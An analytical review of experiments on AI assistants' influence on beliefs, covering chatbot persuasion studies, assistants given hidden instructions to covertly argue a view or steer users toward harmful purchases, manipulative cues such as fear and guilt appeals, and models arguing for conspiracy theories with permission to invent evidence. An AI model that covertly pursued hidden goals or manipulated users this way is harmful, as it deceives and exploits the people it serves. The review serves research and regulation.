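Poor search results probably explain much of this. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Searches that copied the false article's headline or web address brought up at least one unreliable news site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned unreliable results, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without that word. People who saw only reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues caution that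 they didn't assign the quality of the results at random, so people who got bad results may have differed in other ways.

Searching often raised belief in true articles too, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, so part of the effect may be that people become more likely to believe whatever they have just looked up.

These findings seem to contradict the British trials, where search reduced belief in false statements, but the tasks were different. The British participants researched broad policy topics, while the Americans checked a particular article, often within two days of its publication. The articles' newness can't be the whole explanation, because belief in false articles also rose when people searched for them three to six months later. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet.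 Because the effect of web search varies, a regulator can't subtract one fixed amount for it from an assistant's effect.

### Lessons and textbooks

Teaching is supposed to change beliefs, and a good lesson changes them a lot. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. For one topic, half the students worked at home with an AI tutor while the others attended a class built around problem-solving and discussion. For the next topic, the groups swapped. The students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

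The tutor's excess shift was large even compared with a demanding alternative. A rule that treated a large excess shift as a warning would flag this tutor before a mediocre one. As with the coin tosses, the students had asked to be taught and could check the answers.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied new politics textbooks that China introduced between 2004 and 2010. Provinces adopted them in different years, so the researchers could compare students of similar ages who had used old and new books. In a survey of nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. Government documents had set out in advance many of the attitudes that the reform was meant to produce. The evidence that the reform changed behaviour was mixed.

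### Advice and suggested wording

The typical weight of advice is about 0.39 (see the previous section), but it depends on where people think the advice comes from. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. They then showed everyone the same second estimate, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the group told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 in the group told it came from people.

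If the alternative is human advice, the baseline influence on people guessing a stranger's weight is 0.30, and labelling the advice as an algorithm's adds 0.15. Whether that extra influence helps or harms depends on whether the algorithm is better than the human adviser. The task is low-stakes, so these figures may not carry over to advice about surgery or debt.

Telling people how reliable an AI adviser is may not be enough to correct how much weight they give its advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received extra information estimated the accuracy of one type of AI recommendation at 70.9% on average, closer to the true figure of 73.3% than the 65.1% average among people without the information. But the information made no meaningful difference to how they revised their beliefs after a recommendation.

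An assistant can also influence people without appearing to advise them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with the assistant wrote more in favour of its side, and their own opinions also leaned that way in a survey afterwards. Many didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted.

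The users would otherwise have written without help, or with a spelling checker that doesn't promote any view on social media, so the baseline influence is close to zero and almost all of the shift is excess. Because they asked for help with wording and not for a view, this is a mild case of covert steering.

### The results side by side

| Influence | Compared with | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
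| Researching a topic by search or chatbot (Luettgau and colleagues) | Topics not researched | 0.26 | Log-odds, telling true from false |
| Chatbot research (Luettgau and colleagues) | Web search | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | Log-odds, telling true from false |
| BallotBot, source open (Ash and colleagues) | Official voter guide | +13.7 | Percentage points of harder questions answered correctly |
| BallotBot, a week later (Ash and colleagues) | Official voter guide | −0.3 | Percentage points of all questions answered correctly |
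| Biased ranking, unfamiliar politicians (Zweig) | Balanced ranking | About 19 | Percentage points of participants |
| Biased ranking, real Indian election (Zweig) | The same people's earlier choices | 2 to 4 | Percentage points of participants |
| One-sided Google search (Leung and Urminsky) | Search for the opposite side | 0.29 to 1.39 | Standard deviations |
| Searching to check a false article (Aslett and colleagues) | Not searching, or not yet having searched | +5.7 to +10.7 | Percentage points rating it true |
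| AI physics tutor (Kestin and colleagues) | Active class | More than double | Ratio of typical learning gains |
| New politics textbooks (Cantoni and colleagues) | Old textbooks | More favourable to China's government | Direction only |
| Estimate labelled as an algorithm's (Logg and colleagues) | Same estimate labelled as other people's | 0.45 against 0.30 | Weight of advice |
| Slanted writing suggestions (Jakesch and colleagues) | Writing alone | Towards the assistant's side | Direction only |

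These rows can't meaningfully be ranked by size, because even the several that are in percentage points measure different things. BallotBot's 13.7 points refer to quiz answers that people could look up, and the 19 points for biased rankings refer to choices between politicians. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, the search terms moved people in opposite directions, so the gap between the groups combines two effects, each of which would look smaller when compared with a balanced search.

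The rows with conversations need an extra caution. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of any one thing it told them. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to a rude chatbot will have very different conversations with it. A chatbot study's result therefore averages over whatever its participants chose to ask, and other users might ask for something else.

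### Choosing the baseline

Measuring an AI assistant's influence against a baseline of zero would ignore what people would have learned from Google anyway, but the ordinary alternatives aren't neutral either. In the British trials, research with either a chatbot or a search engine moved people in a progressive direction, and Google's results can reinforce the slant of a question. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots' history summaries shifted readers' opinions even when the facts were correct and the questions neutral.

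A regulator can measure what people would probably have done without the assistant, but that may not be a fair standard. Suppose 30% of people believe a false article and searching raises this to 36%, as in the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues. An assistant that also leaves 36% believing it has no excess shift relative to search, so it looks harmless, although it has misled as many people as search did. An assistant that lowers the figure to 20% has an excess shift of 16 points, so it looks more influential because it corrected people.

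The alternative is to compare the assistant with a good source, such as a balanced guide or a competent teacher. This would flag an assistant that is only as bad as a poor search, but someone has to decide which source is good. That is easy for coin tosses but harder for politics, where the Chinese textbooks show what can go wrong if a government chooses. An assistant that taught the same attitudes to students who already used those books might have no excess shift, and people would still disagree about whether it was informing or indoctrinating them.

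Even preferring small shifts in belief is a value judgement. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that returned broader results than the user's question called for, and found that the broader results encouraged people to update their beliefs. A rule that rewarded assistants for leaving opinions alone would favour narrower results, which mostly repeat what people already think.

The ordinary alternative to an assistant also changes over time. As search engines add AI summaries, comparing an assistant with web search increasingly means comparing two AI systems. If both acquire the same slant, the assistant's excess shift over search will stay near zero even as people's beliefs move. Comparing the assistant with a fixed source, such as the same official guide every year, would reveal that drift, but the source would gradually stop resembling what people actually read.

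## How far assistants move beliefs when told to persuade

When people research a topic for themselves, a chatbot seems to change their beliefs about as much as a search engine does. The shifts are often much larger when someone instructs the chatbot to persuade them. Four recent studies measured this in sessions arranged to include a persuasive conversation. A fifth had people use a persuasive assistant in everyday life for eight weeks, and it had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation.

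### Facts persuade more than psychology

In the largest of these studies, a set of three experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. They varied each model's size, its training, the information it had about the user and its strategy to find out what makes a model persuasive.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of opinion change on a 100-point scale. The training that developers add afterwards could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

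The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move the user, then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the persuasive effect of two open-source models by 2.3 points and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small open-source models can run on a laptop, so rules that covered only the largest models wouldn't stop a determined campaign.

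Personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies. Models given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from psychology did worse than that basic instruction: appealing to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

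The extra facts were less reliable. When the March 2025 GPT-4o followed the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. A chatbot of this kind made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

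The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies aren't "more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

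### Voters in three countries

Rand also worked with Hause Lin and others on experiments with chatbots that backed candidates in real elections. In the US study, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, and the researchers then randomly matched each of them with a chatbot that supported one of the two (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the person's views. Each conversation had three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*) and took roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

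In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, Science in Poland reports. Conversations about the candidates' personalities had less effect. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 people in Canada and about 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. Shifts there averaged about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

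The American effect was probably smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about much less, the shift again reached double digits. Biased search rankings also work best on people without firm opinions.

Bailey and Torres put the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The comparison favors the chatbot because a six-minute conversation takes far more of a voter's attention than a typical advertisement. Nature Asia points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That might have made them wary, but it also means they had agreed to listen.

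Using facts was again among the best predictors of persuasion, out of 27 strategies that the researchers identified in the conversations. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate, even though the chatbots were told to be truthful. Two campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instruction to be truthful and still mislead voters to different degrees.

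### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI persuades better than skilled people. They involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. In three of the experiments, they discussed British policies. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

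| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then received a coaching tool, which showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. They moved people only one point more than before, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

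That lead disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Under the limits, the AI's conversations lasted as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims in each fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted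 for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any advantage for AI over humans, which suggests that AI beat the debaters mainly by making more claims rather than by arguing better.

Each extra claim probably adds less than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, the figure from the 2025 experiments, losing 25 claims would have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and ways of counting claims. It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add some weight, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. People would be responding to the content of the claims in the first two cases, but perhaps only to their number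 in the third.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. AI's advantage therefore extends beyond ratings on a scale to what people do with money, though deciding what to do with £1 is very different from choosing a government.

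Most of the effect on political opinions disappeared with time. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Arguing for what is false

If the amount of information persuades people, a model might promote a false belief as easily as a true one. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI model. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised and lowered belief by similar amounts. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to, and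 raised belief by 11.9 points. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.9 points.

In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the assistant argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

In the third experiment, the instruction to use only truthful arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while GPT-4o's arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for the theory, GPT-4o didn't do so, often because it started arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its previous effect. A rough calculation from these figures suggests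 that about three of the seven lost points came from the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory, and about four from weaker arguments in the rest.

The fourth experiment gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. An AI developer can evidently build a model that resists this use.

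The results also support the idea that false claims aren't what makes a model persuasive. Of the three models that complied, Gemini had the highest share of false claims (89%) and the smallest effect, while Claude had the lowest share (41%) and the largest effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure people had the conversation. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company quietly instructed its assistant to promote a view to people using it for other things. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks before the experiment began, the voters used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips.

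The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The assistant was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. Another 1,106 users kept an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also had an unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

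The assistant had fewer openings to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the group it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, but the subject had come up in only 3.4% of their conversations.

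One open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted them by 0.034 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069). In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of people to the assistant's side and the covert arguments 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect. Dividing it by 0.60, as in the tram example, gives about 0.057 standard deviations per exposed user. This assumes that the hidden instruction changed attitudes only through mentions of basic income, which would be false if, for example, it also slanted answers about taxes or welfare that didn't name basic income.

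Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068, because they counted only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Both estimates are less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the lack of openings explains only part of the gap.

Fading probably explains part of the remaining gap. Researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some users had seen their last covert mention weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of that survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the tenfold gap arose because the covert argument was about 2.6 times weaker than the open one even when fresh, fading halved its effect, and failing to reach some people halved it again. This breakdown is only suggestive, because the people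 with recent openings weren't a random group and the estimate for them is imprecise.

The covert argument was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that the amount of information matters. But users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as users with few openings, and were no more persuaded, so repeating a brief mention may not have the effect of a long argument.

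### What the gap means for everyday use

Velez and colleagues argue that laboratory experiments greatly overstate the everyday risk, and Simon also argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence on the world. Few people ask an assistant about any particular political issue. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and that about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

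A company that pushed harder might lose users. Even with this restrained instruction, people in the covert group were more likely to rate the assistant as biased and as trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it, though the differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). People who notice bias may also be harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased.

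The other reading is that the study, which covered one low-interest topic over eight weeks, was too limited to show what a determined company could do. The hidden instruction allowed only a sentence or two at a time. Most users who saw a mention first saw one shortly before the platform changes or in the three weeks after them. The study used ordinary models, without the persuasion training that had worked in 2025. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information.

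Few people have firm views on basic income, which should make them easier to persuade, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. But people also seldom bring up basic income. An assistant would have many more chances to persuade them on a topic they raise constantly, such as their health or what to buy.

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what can happen when the topic does come up by paying users of the same platform to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half of the 4,423 people enrolled, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches towards evidence of benefits. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The hidden instruction shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine,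 when it was no longer detectable.

This test wasn't preregistered and concerned a different topic, so the comparison with basic income is loose. But the assistant hid its purpose in both cases, and the effect was about five times larger when people had come to talk about the subject, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the small effect in the main experiment. The social-media test is probably a better guide to cases where a user asks a question and someone has secretly slanted the answer, though experiments with hidden commercial incentives address those cases more directly.

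A topic that is rare in conversations can still be fairly common among users. In the main experiment, only 0.7% of conversations were about the November 2026 elections, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or nearly one conversation for every two people. These users were paid to chat often and were more politically engaged than most voters, and a few of them may have had many of the conversations. Even so, an assistant that slanted only its answers about elections could reach a sizeable minority of its users in two months.

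The first reading fits better when the fear is that an assistant could change a country's politics by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. The evidence is much less reassuring about slanted answers to questions that people actually ask, and it doesn't apply to a campaign that starts the conversations itself, for example by text message. Such a campaign still has to get people to reply, but it doesn't have to wait for them to mention politics.

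### What a laboratory threshold would capture

The table applies a hypothetical rule to results from Costello and colleagues and from Velez and colleagues. The rule classes any use of AI as high risk if it moved people's beliefs by at least 0.2 standard deviations in an experiment.

| What the assistant did | Shift (standard deviations) | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against a conspiracy theory, with an instruction to be accurate | 0.92 | Yes |
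| Argued for a conspiracy theory, with the same instruction | 0.38 | Yes |
| Argued openly about basic income | 0.36 | Yes |
| Secretly slanted its answers about social media | 0.17 | No |
| Secretly inserted remarks about basic income | 0.03 | No |

The conspiracy figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because participants' starting beliefs were unusually similar. Correcting conspiracy beliefs, most of them false, scores highest, and the two covert uses score lowest. Any threshold low enough to include the secret slant on social media would therefore also include the open argument about basic income and the correction of conspiracy beliefs.

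A laboratory threshold would work well for measuring what a model can do when someone uses it to persuade. It could detect when an update had made a model more persuasive, as happened with GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, or when a safeguard had worked, as with GPT-5.2. It would be most informative about services built to hold persuasive conversations, such as campaign or fundraising chatbots, because their everyday use is closest to the experiments.

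The result would still depend on how the experiment was done. When Velez and colleagues tested their two models on a separate online sample, one open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation in the main experiment. With a threshold of 0.5, both models would have passed it in the separate sample, but the main experiment's result on the same topic would have fallen below it. Testing a model only with its standard instructions would also miss how much more persuasive a campaign could make it by asking for more facts or adding its own training.

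The threshold also wouldn't account for how many people a persuasive conversation reaches. In the basic income experiment, covertly targeting every user moved average opinion as much as one open conversation with about 9% of them would have. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could therefore pass the test and still shift opinion more, in total, than a campaign chatbot that failed it. A company could also pass by keeping its assistant's covert arguments brief. Those arguments would still appear in the assistant's answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors check whether its answers to the same questions change.

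## Telling manipulation from giving reasons

Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling manipulation from rational persuasion, but the main ones all fail on fairly ordinary cases. Researchers have instead tried counting specific tactics, or giving assistants a hidden goal and observing how this affects users.

### Three tests and their counterexamples

One test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues build on this idea, holding that someone is rationally persuaded only if the evidence survives their own scrutiny. An assistant that repeats a brand name until it feels familiar would count as manipulative under this test.

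But harmless influence can bypass reasoning too. When an assistant answers a panicking user in short, calm sentences, the tone helps without the user weighing any argument. The test can also miss lies. If an assistant tells a saver that an account pays 6% interest when it pays 3%, the saver may compare the rates correctly and still choose the wrong account. The lie works only if the saver reasons from it, so it doesn't bypass the saver's reasoning.

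Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) adapts this definition to conversations with AI. The definition suits covert steering well, since investigators can often tell from a company's instructions whether an assistant had a secret goal.

A guilt trip is a counterexample to the requirement that manipulation be hidden. A user tells a companion chatbot that they want to stop using it, and it replies, "After everything we've shared, you're just leaving?" The user may see exactly what the message is for and stay anyway, but most people would still call it manipulative. Concealment isn't enough to make influence manipulative, either. A tutor may ask a question designed to expose a student's mistake without saying so, which is why the definition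 also requires the influence to exploit a vulnerability.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, says that a manipulator tries to get someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an exaggerated fear or undeserved guilt. This test counts both the lie about interest rates and the guilt trip as manipulation, but not emotional appeals that fit the facts, such as an urgent warning about a gas leak.

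If manipulation means intentionally causing a mental state that the influencer considers faulty, the definition works less well when nobody has formed a view about which mental states are faulty. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant by keeping the replies that sell the most, and this happens to favour replies that prey on loneliness. No one at the company has read them, and it is unclear whether the model has any opinion about how lonely customers ought to feel. The persuasion training by Hackenburg and colleagues also selected replies by their predicted effect. A regulator could ignore intention and ask only whether the resulting mental state is faulty, but an honest mistake about a drug dose would then count as manipulation.

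### Counting tactics in transcripts

Akbulut and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by looking for eight specific cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning or scapegoating an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers chose the cues after consulting outside experts. They then tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement.

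The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. The first group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting the riskier of two funds, and was instructed to use manipulative cues. The second talked to a model that had the covert goal but was not asked to use the cues, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third read information cards. Conversations lasted at least five turns.

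Another AI model then checked the replies in the public policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only the covert goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues. An assistant with a covert goal could therefore sometimes manipulate users even if the company didn't ask it to.

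Whether 8.8% is high depends partly on how often the cues appear when an assistant has no goal of its own, which the researchers tested only with simulated users. A model told only to help the user decide produced cues in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for a model with a covert goal and 64.5% for one told to manipulate. The covert goal made cues about twelve times as common. The percentages don't carry over to real users, because the simulated conversations contained more cues overall.

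Some of the 1.9% may have been harmless. Casting doubt on the user's environment was relatively more prominent in these ordinary conversations. Its definition covers raising questions about information from the news media, so it includes an assistant correcting a false news report.

The automated judge was also less reliable on hard cases. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a set that researchers had deliberately filled with borderline replies. When experts labelled a few of these hard replies, their agreement with the lay raters was no better than chance, and their agreement with the AI judge was only slightly better. If a risk tier depended on cue counts, many borderline classifications would therefore depend on which rater counted the cues.

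### What the efficacy results compare

The researchers also measured whether people changed their minds. They counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral, or already leaned toward the model's side, moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted it as "flipped" if someone crossed the midpoint to the model's side. Participants could then make a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or see an adviser, and commit part of their bonus payment.

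The table gives odds ratios relative to the people who read cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and bold marks results whose 95% interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Use manipulative cues | **1.46** | **4.76** | 1.04 |
| Strengthened belief | Covert goal only | **1.39** | **3.53** | **0.73** |
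| Flipped belief | Use manipulative cues | **2.10** | **3.44** | **1.42** |
| Flipped belief | Covert goal only | **1.83** | **3.05** | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Use manipulative cues | **1.34** | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Commitment in principle | Covert goal only | **1.25** | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Use manipulative cues | 1.25 | **1.52** | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Covert goal only | 1.25 | **1.38** | 1.02 |

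The effect was reversed for health (0.73), where half of the people who talked to the model with only a covert goal strengthened their belief, compared with 57.7% of those who read cards. The cards promoted the supplement better, but this doesn't mean that the model put people off it. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other subjects. The researchers suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

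The cards used as the comparison in all these ratios were one-sided. If the researchers wanted someone to favour a supplement, that person read three good reviews of it and three bad reviews of the alternative. The ratios therefore compare the model with another attempt at persuasion rather than with no influence.

The difference matters a great deal for finance, where the odds ratios look alarming. Only 16.8% of people who read the investment cards strengthened their belief, compared with 46.8% for policy and 57.7% for health. When the model was told to manipulate, the shares were 49.1% for finance, 56.2% for policy and 58.7% for health. Health therefore had the largest share of people who strengthened their belief, despite having the lowest odds ratio. Finance still had the largest share of flipped beliefs, at 65.1% compared with 55.1% for health. These percentages have a weakness too,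 because without a neutral comparison group they include any changes that persuasion didn't cause.

More manipulation didn't reliably mean more persuasion. In the policy conversations, asking the model to manipulate people, rather than giving it only a covert goal, more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but raised the share of people who strengthened their belief only from 55.1% to 56.2%. The request did increase persuasion in some other cases, including health, where the share of people who flipped rose from 40.7% to 55.1%. The researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations, so it isn't clear that cues were responsible.

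Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning others and casting doubt on the user's environment were associated with more. The researchers didn't assign cues at random, so the model may have appealed to fear when a user was already resisting. They also didn't correct these results for multiple comparisons.

Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tested a model only in the UK, or measured only beliefs, would have missed this.

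Cue counts are therefore a poor substitute for measuring belief shift, but they may still be useful. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. King, describing the same research for the public, defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. A rule using that definition would not cover an assistant that tried to frighten thousands of users but persuaded none.

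### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

A model with a secret goal can apparently do much of its persuading without being given a list of tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

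In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to a neutral assistant, 42.3% when the assistant had a hidden goal, and 41.5% when it also had a list of psychological tactics. The paper gives two sets of figures for purchases. In the abstract, the rates are 35.8% for the neutral assistant, 62.3% for the hidden goal and 59.6% with tactics added. In the results section, the first two are 28.3% and 61.4%. The hidden goal had a large effect under both sets of figures, and adding tactics didn't increase it.

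The added tactics may have made the assistant's hidden goal easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who faced them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of people whose assistant had only the hidden goal. Most people in both groups still found the assistant helpful.

Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that hidden objectives are enough to drive harm is a little too strong. Besides its objective, the assistant without the list of tactics had each user's personality traits, instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that came with them, and a prompt that offered 100 points for reaching the hidden goal. An assistant whose maker only asked it to favour certain products might have less effect.

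Shen and colleagues used more natural requests. They let 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, about subjects such as money, work or relationships. Some assistants had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user emotionally dependent or steering them towards spending. Others had a prosocial one, such as encouraging support from friends or pointing out cheaper alternatives. Both kinds had instructions to conceal the agenda and could use the same tactics.

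Harmful incentives moved beliefs in the intended direction by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale with generic replies and 10.4 points with personalised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prosocial incentives produced changes of −2.8 points with generic replies and −0.4 points with personalised ones, neither distinguishable from zero.

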